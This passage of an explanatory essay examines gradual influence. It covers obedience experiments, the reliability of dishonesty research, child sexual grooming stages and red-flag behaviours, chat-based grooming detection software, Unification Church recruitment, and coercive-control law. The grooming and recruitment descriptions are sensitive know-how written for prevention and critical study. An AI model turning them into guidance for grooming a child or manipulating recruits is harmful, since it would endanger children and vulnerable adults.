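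The same two researchers tested Gilbert's hypothesis in two studies, published as *Multiple Feet-in-the-Door and Obedience* (2020). The hypothesis has not since become the accepted explanation. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), they list it as one of several competing explanations and favour Milgram's view that participants hand over responsibility to the authority. An article in The Psychologist treats small increments as one of four features that made the procedure hard to resist, along with unclear responsibility, an unfamiliar situation and too little time to think.

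Milgram's other results suggest that small steps achieve little without pressure. When participants could choose the punishment, only 2.5 per cent gave every shock, although they had the same switches. Grzyb and Dolinski also cite an analysis of Milgram's conditions. On average, 55 per cent of people completed the series where stopping meant a direct clash with the experimenter, compared with 11 per cent where it did not. If Gilbert is right, small steps leave people without a good moment to refuse, but someone still has to make refusing unpleasant.

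Modern ethical limits make the hypothesis difficult to test well. Grzyb and Dolinski stop their experiments at the tenth switch, 150 volts, where nearly everyone is still obeying. In the standard condition of their 2025 experiment, 4 of 40 people refused to go that far. In a condition where participants had first taught the learner, 9 of 40 refused, but even this difference was not statistically significant. An experiment of this size could easily miss a moderate effect of removing the early steps. No ethical experiment can show how the steps affect obedience between 150 and 450 volts, the range where the hypothesis matters most.

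### How reliable the cheating studies are

Research on dishonesty has a poor record in general. In *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, Bartoš (2024) collected 286 test results from 99 articles. From the pattern of significant results, he estimated that about 38 per cent of the significant studies would produce a significant result again if repeated exactly, with the same number of people. About two-thirds of the published tests were significant, but his model implies that only about 8 per cent of all the tests researchers ran were significant, most likely because many studies without significant results were never published.

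These figures describe a body of work and don't show whether a particular study is sound. Bartoš's articles all appeared before 2019 and used at least one of four common tasks, such as reporting a die roll or a coin flip. The penny jars and the bribery game are not among those four. He suggests that results are more likely to replicate when samples are large and the statistical evidence is strong, for example with a p-value below 0.001. Gino and Bazerman's main result met the second condition and still failed to replicate, so a low p-value is a limited safeguard.

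The bribery result has somewhat better support than the others, because it recurred in four experiments and the researchers made their data and materials public. Still, one team ran all four experiments, using the same game. Reeck and Ariely's reanalysis supports Welsh's finding less than a new experiment would, because it uses the same participants. Published effects also tend to be larger than the true ones. If the true gap between gradual and abrupt temptation were half the reported size, a new study would need about 165 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, more than three times as many as Welsh's team had.

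## Child sexual grooming and attempts to recognise it early

Child sexual grooming is the process of preparing a child for sexual abuse while keeping others from noticing. No ethical experiment can reproduce it, so researchers depend on survivors' memories, interviews with offenders and logs of online chats. These sources can cover months or years, far longer than any laboratory study of small steps, but most concern cases whose outcome is already known. A relative or teacher watching at the time sees only a series of acts, most of which look kind.

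### The Sexual Grooming Model

The Sexual Grooming Model divides in-person grooming into five stages. An offender selects a child, often one who is lonely or has little supervision, and then finds ways to be alone with the child. The offender wins the trust of the child and nearby adults, and gradually gets the child used to sexual talk and physical contact. After the abuse, the offender uses affection, blame or threats to keep the child silent.

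Winters, Jeglic and Kaylor (2020) tested the model in *Validation of the Sexual Grooming Model of Child Sexual Abusers*. They collected 77 possible grooming behaviours from 51 articles and books, then asked people who had published on grooming to rate the relevance of each behaviour and stage. Of the 44 people they could reach, 18 replied. An item stayed in the model if at least 14 of the 18 considered it relevant. All five stages met this threshold, with 16 or 17 votes each, as did 42 of the behaviours. Babysitting a child and driving a child home were dropped after receiving only 10 votes each.

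This kind of validation shows that experts agree on the model, which is weaker evidence than showing that it fits real cases. The experts had also written some of the literature used to compile the list, though they still rejected nearly half the list. Winters and colleagues add that nobody knows whether every offender goes through all five stages, or does so in order. A parent who abuses a child, for instance, already has access to the child. A family that has seen no sign of one stage therefore can't assume that the later ones are far off.

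### Behaviours that separate abuse from ordinary contact

Jeglic, Winters and Johnson (2023), in *Identification of red flag child sexual grooming behaviors*, asked 411 adult survivors of child sexual abuse which of the 42 grooming behaviours applied to their own case. They put similar questions to 502 adults with no history of abuse about a man each had spent a lot of time with in childhood, who could be a relative, a friend or acquaintance, or a community figure such as a coach. Survivors reported 13.7 of the behaviours on average, and the comparison group reported 6.8 even though they had not been abused.

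The table shows some of the results from Jeglic and colleagues.

| Behaviour of the adult | Survivors | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Was charming or likeable | 72% | 75% |
| Gave rewards or privileges | 24% | 19% |
| Gave the child attention | 58% | 30% |
| Did activities alone with the child | 59% | 29% |
| Used inappropriate sexual language | 36% | 9% |
| Encouraged secrets | 32% | 3% |
| Separated the child from family and friends | 29% | 2% |

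Behaviours that build trust did least to separate the groups. Sexual talk and contact did most: survivors reported 3.2 of the ten behaviours in that stage, and the comparison group 0.4. These signs tend to come late, often just before the abuse, so Jeglic and colleagues advise investigating any of them immediately. Cutting a child off from family and friends, which abusive partners also do to adults, can show earlier. It was 14 times as common among survivors. (The paper says 20 times, but that figure compares odds, not percentages.)

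Whether an act is a warning sign can depend on who does it. In the comparison group, 36 per cent of those who described a relative had received rewards or privileges from him, compared with 6 per cent of those who described a community figure. It is therefore worth asking about a coach who gives presents to one child, whereas presents from an uncle are not in themselves a warning sign.

The survey probably exaggerates some of these differences. Survivors answered questions about what the abuser may have done "to gain access or isolate you", while the comparison group answered more neutral questions about how the man had met and spent time with them. One item was whether the man had manipulated the family to gain access to the child. Answering yes requires a view of his motives, which survivors had learned from the abuse itself.

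### Why one act proves little

Suppose that one in 100 men who spend time with children in some setting is grooming a child. Using the survey's percentages, learning that a man does activities alone with a child raises the chance that he is grooming from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. Learning that he separates a child from family and friends raises it to about 12 per cent. That is ample reason to investigate, but most of the men who do this would still be innocent.

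Several signs together are stronger evidence than one, and Winters and colleagues recommend looking for clusters. But multiplying the effects of the signs as if they were independent would overstate the evidence, because many of them also occur together in innocent relationships. A devoted grandfather, for example, spends time alone with a child, gives her attention and buys her presents.

Grooming is also hard to see because offenders work on the adults around the child. All 18 experts rated manipulating the family as relevant. In *Obstacles in the Process of Dealing With Child Sexual Abuse*, which draws on interviews by Germany's independent inquiry, survivors describe being manipulated along with the people around them. A mother may be grateful for an offender's help with childcare, while school staff admire him as a dedicated volunteer. Each sees only part of the pattern and has a reason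 to think well of him. Charm was about equally common in abusers and in ordinary men, so it is not a sign that a man is safe.

### How knowing the outcome changes what people see

After an arrest, people often ask why nobody noticed sooner. Winters and Jeglic (2016) investigated this in *I Knew It All Along* with 526 students at a university focused on criminal justice. The students read about John, a teacher who coached a boy's baseball team. Some read a version in which he showed common grooming behaviours, and others read the same version with a final paragraph about his conviction for molesting 20 children. In a third version, John behaved innocently.

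The researchers told the students who knew about the conviction to ignore it and rate how likely they would otherwise have thought it was that John was a child molester. Their average answer was 61 out of 100. Students who read the same story without the ending averaged 31, and those who read the innocent version averaged 17. The grooming behaviours had raised suspicion by 14 points, and knowing the outcome added another 30. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how well we would have predicted something once we know it happened.

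Winters and Jeglic take the rating of 31 as a sign that students did not find the behaviour very alarming. But 31 is high for a probability, and so is 17 for a coach who has done nothing odd. The 14-point difference better measures what the students recognised. They mostly noticed physical contact and being alone with children, and seldom noticed the choice of a vulnerable child or unusual kindness.

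Winters and Jeglic (2016) followed up in *Stages of Sexual Grooming* by giving 393 students stories that contained one stage of grooming, all four stages that come before abuse, or none. The average rating was 17 with all four stages and 13 with none, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The new stories left out some acts from the earlier experiment, including the one that had worried readers most, the boy sitting on John's lap. Recognition in the first experiment may have depended on a few conspicuous acts like that. With only about 65 students per story, the follow-up could also have missed a modest difference.

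Spenard and Cash (2022), in *Retrospective Perceptions of Grooming in Same-Sex versus Opposite-Sex Child Sexual Abuse*, found the hindsight bias again. According to Jeglic and colleagues, the study's 156 students also showed some ability to recognise grooming. All three experiments asked students to judge a stranger from a written description. A real colleague or relative would know much more about John, but might also like him and owe him favours.

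Hindsight bias can lead people to blame families unfairly. It also makes reviews written after a conviction unreliable evidence of how visible the signs were beforehand. A fairer test would be to give reviewers the records of several adults, only some of whom later abused a child, without telling them which.

### Software that looks for grooming in chats

Software can read far more conversations than any person and judge them while they are still going on. Early research, however, studied finished chats. PAN's *Sexual Predator Identification 2012* (2012) describes a competition in which 16 teams tried to identify predators from chat logs. *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile Detection in Chat Rooms*, a paper by one of the teams, reports that 142 of the 97,671 users in the training data were predators.

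The winning team scored 0.935 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged users who really are predators) with recall (the share of predators flagged), giving more weight to precision. The second task, finding the particular lines that showed grooming, was harder. The best score was 0.476 on a measure that favours recall, and the team that had won the first task scored almost nothing. This may be largely because the teams had no guidelines on which lines counted.

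Vogt, Leser and Akbik (2021), in *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats*, point out that the competition data consist of short fragments in no order, so a good score on them does not show how early in a relationship the software would have raised the alarm. In their own task, the software reads a chat from the beginning and decides after each new message whether to give a warning. Their dataset, PANC, contains 497 complete chats with predators and about 29,000 innocent fragments from the competition.

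Their program uses BERT, a language model, to classify the most recent 50 messages as a block. It warns only when about half of the last ten blocks look suspicious, so one odd exchange is not enough to trigger a warning. It never declares a chat safe while messages are still arriving, because a harmless opening doesn't show what will follow.

The best version found 96 per cent of the grooming fragments, and 82 per cent of the fragments it flagged were grooming. On the complete chats, which averaged about 2,000 messages, half of its warnings came within 18 messages. For comparison, in chats that researchers had labelled by hand, about 20 grooming messages had typically appeared after 90 messages.

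This speed is impressive but also a reason for caution. Eighteen messages are too few to reveal a slow pattern, so the program must have reacted to something in the opening exchanges, which could include differences between the websites the two kinds of chat came from. Vogt and colleagues do not consider their models ready for real use.

### What decoys cannot show

The chats in these datasets came from the Perverted Justice Foundation, whose adult volunteers posed as children online to help convict offenders. Vogt and colleagues cite research showing that these chats lack the forceful persuasion and extortion found in real cases. A decoy who wants evidence may also keep a conversation going when a child would become frightened or leave.

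The innocent chats came from public chat rooms and from Omegle, a site that paired strangers, so they contain few close relationships. Software trained on them may misclassify affection between real friends or partners as grooming. The data also date from 2012 or earlier and contain no emojis.

Real conversations would be better, but privacy and the law make them very hard to obtain. *Toward Integrated Solutions* (2025), a review of research on online grooming, still lists artificial set-ups and limited authenticity among the main problems with the available data. *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators* (2025) explores federated learning, which trains a shared model on many devices without collecting their messages in one place. This could make families and companies more willing to contribute real chats, though someone would still have to label them.

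### The cost of false alarms

The program's precision of 82 per cent depends on how common grooming is in the data. In the PANC test set, about one fragment in nine was grooming. The published figures imply that the program wrongly flagged about 2.6 per cent of the innocent fragments.

Suppose instead that one conversation in 10,000 involves grooming, and that the program's error rates stay the same. In a million conversations, it would catch 96 of the 100 grooming cases and flag about 25,600 innocent conversations. Only about one warning in 270 would be correct. To make half of the warnings correct, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2.6 per cent to about 0.01 per cent without missing more real cases.

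Longer conversations give the program more chances to raise a false alarm. If its errors were independent, an innocent chat would have an even chance of triggering a warning by its 27th fragment. Errors within one chat are probably related, so false alarms may be rarer than that, but Vogt and colleagues had no complete innocent chats to measure the rate on. They found the usual trade-off between delay and false alarms. Requiring more suspicious blocks before a warning made warnings more accurate but later, and the program missed more predators.

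A false alarm can expose a child's private messages to strangers or send the police to an innocent person's home. It also takes time that investigators could spend on a real case. But a missed case can leave a child to be abused, so a platform can't solve this problem by requiring near-certainty before anyone reviews the messages.

### Systems in use in 2025 and 2026

Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, uses a system called Sentinel that leaves the final judgement to people. When it announced Sentinel's open-source release, Roblox (2025) explained that friendly messages can take on a different meaning over a longer history, especially between users of different ages. According to ROOST, an organisation that shares safety tools, Sentinel compares a user's recent messages with examples of harmless chat and with messages that moderators removed for endangering children. It then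 adds up weak signals across many messages, much as a cumulative-sum detector does, and passes the pattern to human investigators.

Roblox says Sentinel helped its staff make about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2025. According to PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox deploys Sentinel AI to detect harmful chat messages* (2025), the system scans over six billion messages a day. That is roughly one report for every 900 million messages. If one message in a million were falsely flagged, investigators would face about 6,000 false alarms a day.

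The number of reports shows that the system finds cases worth passing on, but not how many it misses. The Star's *Roblox rolls out open-source AI system to protect kids from predators* (2025) notes that the release came as the company faced lawsuits accusing it of doing too little to protect children. In a document for US Senator Chuck Grassley, Roblox says it changed its reporting threshold to reduce the "noise" of reports that nobody could act on. A stricter threshold saves investigators' time but can leave out real cases.

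*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) likewise treats context as essential, since the same message can be harmless in one conversation and grooming in another. The researchers grouped chat messages into 38,856 conversations of 50 lines each, partly to keep them manageable for language models and human reviewers, and partly because models tend to make less use of information in the middle of a long text. Fifty lines are enough to show what a remark was replying to, but they cover only a small part of a relationship that runs to 2,000 messages.

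### Rules that forbid an early step

Software and bystanders both have to infer an adult's intentions from ambiguous behaviour. Winters and Jeglic caution that it is unclear whether people who recognise a warning sign will act on it. A rule about conduct avoids the need to infer intentions. For example, a sports club can forbid its coaches to meet a child alone out of sight, or to exchange private messages with a child without including a parent, whatever the reason.

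Jeglic and colleagues recommend that organisations prohibit certain kinds of contact outside an adult's role. They advise families to do activities together when a coach or teacher seeks out their company. They also repeat advice from a 1995 study of convicted offenders that parents should raise children with a "no secrets" attitude.

An act can be poor evidence of grooming and still be worth forbidding. Time alone with a child was common among harmless men, so it does little to identify an offender. But a ban only has to remove an opportunity that abusers rely on and that other adults can mostly do without.

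A clear rule also makes breaches more informative. Suppose that, after a club forbids hidden meetings, 2 per cent of harmless coaches and 20 per cent of those who are grooming a child still arrange them. Such meetings would then be ten times as common among groomers, whereas time alone was only twice as common among abusers in the survey. I made up these figures, but the rule should still make breaches more informative as long as harmless coaches obey it more readily than groomers do. With a rule in place, a colleague can also object to a locked door without accusing anybody of abuse. A written rule also does not change as a family grows used to someone, although people's sense of what is normal does.

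The main objection is that such rules can discourage good relationships. Jeglic and colleagues cite an analysis of 70 youth mentoring programmes, which found that participants had better school results and fewer behavioural and psychological problems. Children with the least support at home may benefit most from a mentor, although they are also more exposed to abuse. Banning all private conversations would make it harder for a child to tell a teacher about abuse at home. It makes more sense to forbid secrecy than closeness. For example, a mentor and a child can talk out of earshot in a room with a window, while other adults know that they are meeting.

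A rule can also cover the wrong places. *An Analysis of Sexual Grooming in Cases of Child Sexual Abuse* (Jeglic and Winters, 2024) found that most of the abuse by educators took place on school property during the school day, so a school that bans only outside contact would miss it. Rules are even harder to apply within families, because no organisation can stop an uncle from being alone with his nephew. There, protection depends more on supervision and on children being able to talk to their parents. Supervision was lacking for 34 per cent of survivors and 9 per cent of the comparison group, and Jeglic and colleagues suggest free or cheap childcare and summer camps for parents who can't always be there.

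The evidence for these rules is indirect. The surveys show that isolation and secrecy often accompany abuse, but they did not compare organisations that forbid them with those that do not. A rule against secret contact also works only if someone finds out it has been broken, and often only the child can report it. According to *Why They Speak Up (or Don't)*, a study of adolescents groomed online, offenders may present the relationship as something special that needs protecting from others, or threaten to release sexual images if the child tells anyone. Children therefore need to know in advance that the rule binds the adult, and that they will not be in trouble for reporting secret contact, even if they went along with it.

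## Recruitment into high-control religious groups

Research on grooming mostly starts from cases that ended in abuse, so it tells us little about approaches that failed. We know more about failed attempts to recruit people to the Unification Church, because researchers in the late 1970s followed everyone who came to certain workshops, including the people who went home. Sun Myung Moon founded the church in Seoul in 1954, and his followers believed he was the Messiah. Western converts, known as Moonies, often gave up a degree or a career to raise money in the street, and married partners Moon had chosen for them. They were very visible, but Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, doubts that there were ever more than a few thousand in the West during the 1970s and 1980s.

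### Friendship first, doctrine later

In the early 1960s, the sociologists Lofland and Stark studied the Unification Church's first American converts. In *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965), they proposed that conversion requires seven conditions, each of which narrows the pool of possible recruits. The convert has felt frustrated for a long time, tends to see problems in religious terms, and is already looking for a new faith. He meets the group at a turning point, such as failing at college, makes a friend in it, and has no close friend outside it who holds him back. Someone who meets these six conditions will say that he believes. The seventh, daily contact with committed members, makes him a full-time worker.

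Friendship usually came before belief. Miss Lee, the missionary who brought the church to America, recalled that at her own conversion she "could not agree with the message intellectually" but felt alive among its followers. Another woman held out for eleven months before she gave up her flat and moved in with the group. Within two months, her lukewarm belief had turned into total dedication. A newly married student whose wife could not accept the group left it in tears, still thinking that its message was probably true.

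Lofland and Stark's model fits all 15 converts for whom they had full information, but they had built it from the same small group. In *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, Snow and Phillips tested it on another movement and found little support for any of its conditions except friendship with members and intensive contact. According to Breschel, Lofland later said he had never meant the model to apply more widely.

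By then the church had also changed its methods. Its early members had often gone to other groups' religious meetings and posed as seekers, with little success. From about 1972, recruiters in California followed an organised sequence of steps, which Lofland described in a 1978 revision of his account. A recruiter struck up a conversation in a public place and invited the person to dinner and a lecture. The recruit then spent a weekend away from people outside the group, received a great deal of affection, and faced growing demands on their time. The *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* calls the revision dramatic. The revised account covers what recruiters do much more fully than the original.

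Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, studied the British version of the Unification Church's workshops for her book *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). According to Barker's *In God's Name*, guests at the residential weekend had little chance to talk to one another without a member present, and a member would often accompany them even to the bathroom. Guests who wanted to continue went on to longer workshops of up to three weeks, and then to full-time membership.

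Around San Francisco, recruiters for Moon's church generally hid what they were recruiting for. The New York Review of Books describes Chris, a Berkeley recruit who was working full time for the church barely six weeks after his first dinner with the group. He had agreed to that dinner and each step that followed before the church let him learn its central claim, that Moon was the Messiah. He sold flowers in the street and told buyers the money was for deprived children, when it went into Moon's bank accounts. The church had taught him that such "heavenly deception" was justified.

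### What happened to a thousand guests

Barker followed more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a workshop in the London area in 1979. In *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, Barker (2011) reports that 90 per cent did not join, and that most of those who did had left of their own accord within two years. According to The Spectator, 10 per cent joined for more than a week and 4 per cent were full-time members two years later, so about two-fifths of those who joined stayed. Some summaries of the book say that 8 per cent joined, which would mean about half stayed.

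Barker put the church's British membership at under 150, which gives a rough check on these figures. If about 100 people joined each year and the total stayed below 150, the average member stayed at most about eighteen months. Some may have moved to a branch abroad rather than left the church, but the estimate agrees well with her finding that most left within two years.

Even the 1,000 guests were a select group, since all had accepted an invitation. British Religion in Numbers, a catalogue of survey data, lists 1,621 workshop applicants in Barker's data for 1978 and 1979. Members must have approached many more people in the street. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter followed 104 potential converts in the United States around the same time, and Barker calls his results "remarkably similar" to her own. At her rates, about 10 of his 104 would have joined and 4 would have remained after two years,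 which is too few to show what distinguishes those who stay.

Barker tested the popular claim that the church's methods were irresistible and irreversible. Her figures refute that claim, but they don't show that the workshops had little effect. Suppose only 1 in 1,000 similar people would have joined after an ordinary lecture. A workshop that recruited 100 in 1,000 would then have made joining a hundred times as likely, even though 90% of guests didn't join. Measuring the effect would require randomly assigning people to a workshop or a lecture, which Barker could not do.

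### The dispute over brainwashing

In November 1978, more than 900 followers of the American preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana. Most drank poison, some perhaps unwillingly, in a ritual they had rehearsed several times. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, writes that the public then became much more willing to believe that new religions brainwashed people, although Jones's group differed from the others in important ways. In a survey of Washington residents two months after the deaths, more than a quarter of respondents said they disliked a cult that the researchers had made up.

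The theory of brainwashing came from research on Chinese prisons and re-education centres. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed people who had been through them, and described conditions that included control over whom people could talk to and what they could hear. The psychologist Margaret Singer applied similar ideas to new religions. In *Brainwashing and the Cults*, Melton quotes her as saying that such groups use pressures that "constrict attention, limit personal relationships, and devalue reasoning". *Extreme Influence* also describes high-control groups as able to change attitudes substantially through a mixture of coercion, persuasion and group pressure.

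Critics of the church also objected that staged disclosure undermines consent. A recruit who agrees to a dinner, then a weekend, then a week has consented to each, but not to giving up a career for Moon, because nobody has mentioned it. By the time somebody does, most of the recruit's new friends may be members.

Barker, James Richardson and other sociologists replied that converts were free to leave and that most did. In their view, workshops mainly select people who are already receptive. Melton, another critic of the brainwashing theory, points out that Edgar Schein, who also interviewed the prisoners, considered physical confinement essential. Even with confinement, the methods worked on only a minority, who tended to revert after release. Singer's evidence was also one-sided, because most of the former members she saw had been through deprogramming, in which hired specialists seized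 converts and held them until they gave up their faith.

These replies answer the claim that converts were captives better than they answer the objection about consent. The 900 refusals do not show that the other 100 guests knew what they were accepting. Barker's own definition of choice requires people to anticipate their options and judge them by their existing values. Someone who does not know which church is running the weekend cannot do that. Some converts may even have left because they found out only later what they had joined.

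US courts were at first divided over the theory. In 1977 the parents of five members asked a California court for legal control over their adult children to have them deprogrammed. Singer testified in support and the court agreed, but an appeal court overturned the decision. Later, a former member of the Hare Krishna movement won a $10 million judgment at trial, largely because of Singer's testimony.

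In 1987, the American Psychological Association signed a court brief stating that the brainwashing theory had no scientific backing. It soon withdrew its name because a task force it had set up under Singer was still studying the question. That May, the American Psychological Association (1987) rejected the task force's report for lacking "scientific rigor" and an even-handed approach. Opponents of the theory often cite this decision as a refutation, but the board said in the same memorandum that it did not have enough information to take a position. One outside reviewer wrote that there were "no good, hard data" in the field, which is equally a problem for people who are sure that the groups' methods are harmless.

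In 1990 a federal court in California refused to let Singer testify about thought reform in *United States v. Fishman*, because scientists did not generally accept her theory. Introvigne writes in *Brainwashing* (2022) that most academics and courts have long rejected such theories. But *Contemporary Uses of the Brainwashing Concept* (2008) says that some academics, lawyers and former members still found the idea useful, and that scholars on both sides had reputations at stake. The Unification Church also paid for conferences that sociologists, including Barker, attended, though she obtained independent funding for her study.

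### Telling a filter from a transformation

A group can end up with the same membership whether it changes people or only filters them. Suppose 1,000 guests arrive at a workshop, 40 with a commitment to the church of 80 out of 100 and the rest with a commitment of 20. Nobody's commitment ever changes, but the less committed gradually leave. The average is about 22 at the first weekend, 44 among the 100 who join, if they include all 40 of the committed, and 80 two years later, when only those 40 remain. A researcher who surveyed whoever was present at each stage would see average commitment rise steadily.

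Now suppose all 1,000 arrive at 20, and the church moves 40 of them to 80 in small steps while the others leave. After two years the membership looks the same, but each remaining member has moved 60 points instead of none. To tell the two processes apart, a researcher would have to measure everyone on arrival. To show that the church caused the change, the researcher would also have to compare the members with similar people who were never invited. Lofland and Stark's converts were already searching for a faith at a turning point in their lives, and some might have changed a good deal without meeting Miss Lee.

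The available evidence suggests that the church attracted people with a suitable outlook and then changed what they believed. Barker compared people who joined with people who did not, and with people of similar age and background who had no involvement with the church. The joiners tended to be idealistic and middle class, and were often looking for a religious answer to the world's problems. That is selection, but being idealistic is very different from believing that Moon is the Messiah. Lofland and Stark's converts already believed in active spirits before they met the group, but they only began to expect the imminent end of the existing world when they converted.

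Barker also describes a woman she calls Amy, who went much further in a different movement. Amy answered an advertisement for yoga classes, took more classes and moved in with the group, attracted partly by its schools for orphans. She had not heard of its guru when she joined. Later she went to a remote training centre, where a trainer starved, humiliated and sexually abused her, and she eventually took part in an attempted hijacking. Barker rejects the idea that Amy was a "brainwashed zombie" and attributes the change to many influences that built up over time. A wish to help orphans may explain why Amy joined, but it can hardly explain the hijacking. This is a single case, recounted years later, and such accounts leave out people who quit after the first few yoga classes.

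Surveys of people who stay can also make a group seem better for its members than it is. *The "Moonies"* reports a late-1970s survey in which 237 current members described more distress before their conversion than afterwards. The church may have helped them, but people it made worse could have left before the survey. Studying only deprogrammed former members creates the opposite bias. When James Lewis and David Bromley compared former members by how they had left, those whom deprogrammers had taken by force had far more psychological symptoms than the rest. Melton concludes that coercive deprogramming caused much of the harm. That is plausible, but families may also have been most willing to pay for deprogramming when a son or daughter was already in a bad state.

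### Attempts to prevent or undo recruitment

Parents often thought their child had changed suddenly when the change had been gradual. Melton notes that converts had usually been dissatisfied for some time before the visible break. Robbins, in *Constructing Cultist Mind Control*, adds that close-knit groups act as substitute families, which disturbs the converts' own families. Some parents hired deprogrammers, whose methods were illegal. According to Barker, converts frequently returned to the movement after deprogramming, more fanatical than before and no longer trusting their parents.

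Exit counselling replaced force with conversations the member agrees to. Its success is hard to judge because so many members leave anyway. If 60 of every 100 new members leave within two years without help, a counsellor whose clients leave at the same rate has not shown that counselling affects whether members leave, though some may have left sooner. A fair test would compare the clients with similar members whose families simply kept in touch. Barker founded a charity, Inform, to give families reliable information about new religions. She found from experience, rather than from a controlled comparison, that an outsider who understood both sides could often get parents and children talking again.

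Disclosure rules would act earlier in recruitment. David Molko and Tracy Leal sued the Unification Church, saying that recruiters had concealed the church's identity until the two were deeply involved. A trial judge dismissed the case, but in 1988 the California Supreme Court allowed their fraud claims to proceed. A court can decide whether a recruiter lied about the group's name without deciding whether the group's beliefs are true or whether it overpowered anyone's will. If recruiters also had to explain at the first invitation what full membership involves, guests could consider the whole commitment, not just the next step. Comparing how many guests joined before and after such a rule would show how much recruitment had depended on concealment.

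A 2001 French law punishes anyone who exploits a person in a state of "psychological subjection" and so leads them to do something seriously harmful to themselves. The state must result from serious or repeated pressure, or from techniques that impair judgement. Because repeated pressure counts, a prosecutor can rely on many small acts together, as under some countries' domestic abuse laws. The 2001 law required proof of exploitation. A law of May 2024 made it an offence to put or keep a person in that state, if this seriously damages their health or leads them to a seriously harmful act.

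French judges still have to decide when pressure impairs judgement, which is much the same question Singer and Barker disagreed about. A strict monastery also puts repeated pressure on its novices, but it can't be prosecuted for strictness alone because the offence requires serious harm. That requirement also means the criminal law usually intervenes after the harm has occurred. Convictions show that courts can apply the offence, but testing whether it deters recruiters would require counts of people approached, recruited and harmed before and after each law.

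## Coercive control and laws that judge a pattern of conduct

Most domestic abuse laws that count repeated acts together, as the French law does, draw on the work of the American sociologist Evan Stark, particularly his book *Coercive Control* (2007). In a bulletin of the same name, Stark (2010) describes a pattern in which partners, mostly men, combine repeated physical abuse with intimidation, sexual degradation, isolation and control. A man might read his partner's messages, keep her bank card and expect her home by six. If he hit her once for coming home late, a glance at the clock may be enough to intimidate her the next time. Isolation makes the other tactics more effective, because nobody is around to tell her the rules are strange or to lend her money to leave.

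Police officers usually see only one incident in a pattern of coercive control. StopVAW's *Coercive Control* explains that the traditional approach measures the severity of domestic violence by the harm done in each separate incident, so a slap or a broken phone looks minor. In *Looking Beyond Domestic Violence*, Stark (2012) blames this model more than poor policing for the limited effect of arrests and prosecutions. Even a conscientious officer who assesses each visit separately will respond to the tenth as mildly as to the first, much as a step detector misses a gradual change.

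Stark based the book largely on his forensic caseload, and cases that need an expert witness tend to be severe. In an interview for the documentary Power and Control, he said he believed 60 per cent of battering cases had this extended pattern. His account is therefore better evidence of how control works than of how common it is.

Victims may also judge incidents one at a time. The Domestic Abuse Commissioner's *Shifting the scales* (2025), a report to the UK Parliament, says that victims endure abuse for more than two years on average before they seek any support. In a survey it cites, 43 per cent of people who had not told the police about a partner's abuse thought it too trivial or not worth reporting, and 7 per cent feared more violence if they involved the police. Some of those incidents may really have been minor, and people under the tightest control are probably the least able to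 answer a survey freely.

### Changed preferences and suppressed preferences

The woman whose trust in her family fell from 80 to 20 had changed her mind. Suppose instead that her partner reads her monthly answers and flies into a rage whenever she mentions her sister. Out of fear, she writes 20 and stops visiting, though her private trust in her family is still 80. Her behaviour has changed as much as in the first case, without any change in her preference.

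A woman who has been hiding a preference from a controlling partner may reveal it in private. If a doctor sees her alone and she believes her partner won't find out, she may say that she misses her sister. She may also phone her sister within days of leaving him. A woman whose preference has changed would tell the doctor what she tells everyone else, and might not call her sister even after the relationship ended. To detect that kind of change, somebody has to know what she used to want and find out how she came to want something else.

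Each test can mislead when applied to the wrong case. A private interview will wrongly reassure a doctor if the woman sincerely repeats what her partner has taught her. A record of her earlier wishes adds little if she still has those wishes but is too frightened to act on them. The help she needs also depends on the case. A frightened woman may need money, somewhere to live and a court order, whereas one who has come to distrust her family may need time and patient contact with them before she wants any of these.

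Real cases are often mixed. In *Rise in coercive control charges marks a decade of progress*, the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most serious crime in England and Wales, describes two women abused by the same man. When he blocked Maggie's friends and told her what to wear, she at first thought he was looking out for her. Sophia felt guilty about talking to male friends she had known for years, and when she tried to leave, he threatened suicide. Neither woman says she came to want a controlled life, but their understanding of his behaviour changed. Sophia grasped how serious it was only when she saw the list of charges against him.

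### The offence in England and Wales

Section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015* makes controlling or coercive behaviour a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. A prosecutor has to prove four things.

The conduct must be repeated or continuous, but the section sets no minimum number of acts and does not define "controlling" or "coercive". The official definition, used by Britain's statistics office (ONS, 2025), describes controlling behaviour as a range of acts designed to make someone subordinate or dependent, such as isolating them from support, exploiting their resources, depriving them of the means to escape and regulating their daily lives. None of these acts has to be a crime on its own, which makes the offence a legal counterpart of the cumulative-sum detector.

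The way a court sets out the evidence can make a pattern easier or harder to see. In the family courts, which often deal with the same allegations as the criminal courts, lawyers may list each allegation separately in a document called a Scott schedule. Hardcastle and Atkinson, of the law firm Kingsley Napley, say in *A reflection on 10 years of the offence of controlling and coercive behaviour* that this is often inappropriate for coercive control and that a narrative statement may work better. A judge who rules on 30 separate allegations may find each one trivial and never consider whether they form a pattern.

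The offence requires a personal connection between the two people, who must be current or former partners, relatives, or parents of the same child. Since April 2023 it has also covered abuse by a former partner after separation and by relatives who live elsewhere. It does not cover a coach or religious recruiter who has no such connection to the victim, or the treatment of a child under 16 by someone responsible for that child.

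The behaviour must have a serious effect on the victim. It must either make the victim fear violence on at least two occasions or cause serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupts their usual day-to-day activities. Both tests are much better suited to cases where the victim's preferences are suppressed than to cases where they are changed. If a woman's partner has led her to conclude calmly that her sister is a bad influence, her preferences may have shifted a great deal without her feeling fear or distress. Unless other parts of his conduct frighten or distress her, there may be no offence until she sees the relationship differently.

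The word "usual" also does not specify which period of the victim's life is the baseline. If it meant whatever the victim does now, a woman who has not seen a friend for three years would show no change. Prosecutors' guidance gives examples such as a change in how someone socialises or works, which implies a comparison with how that person lived earlier.

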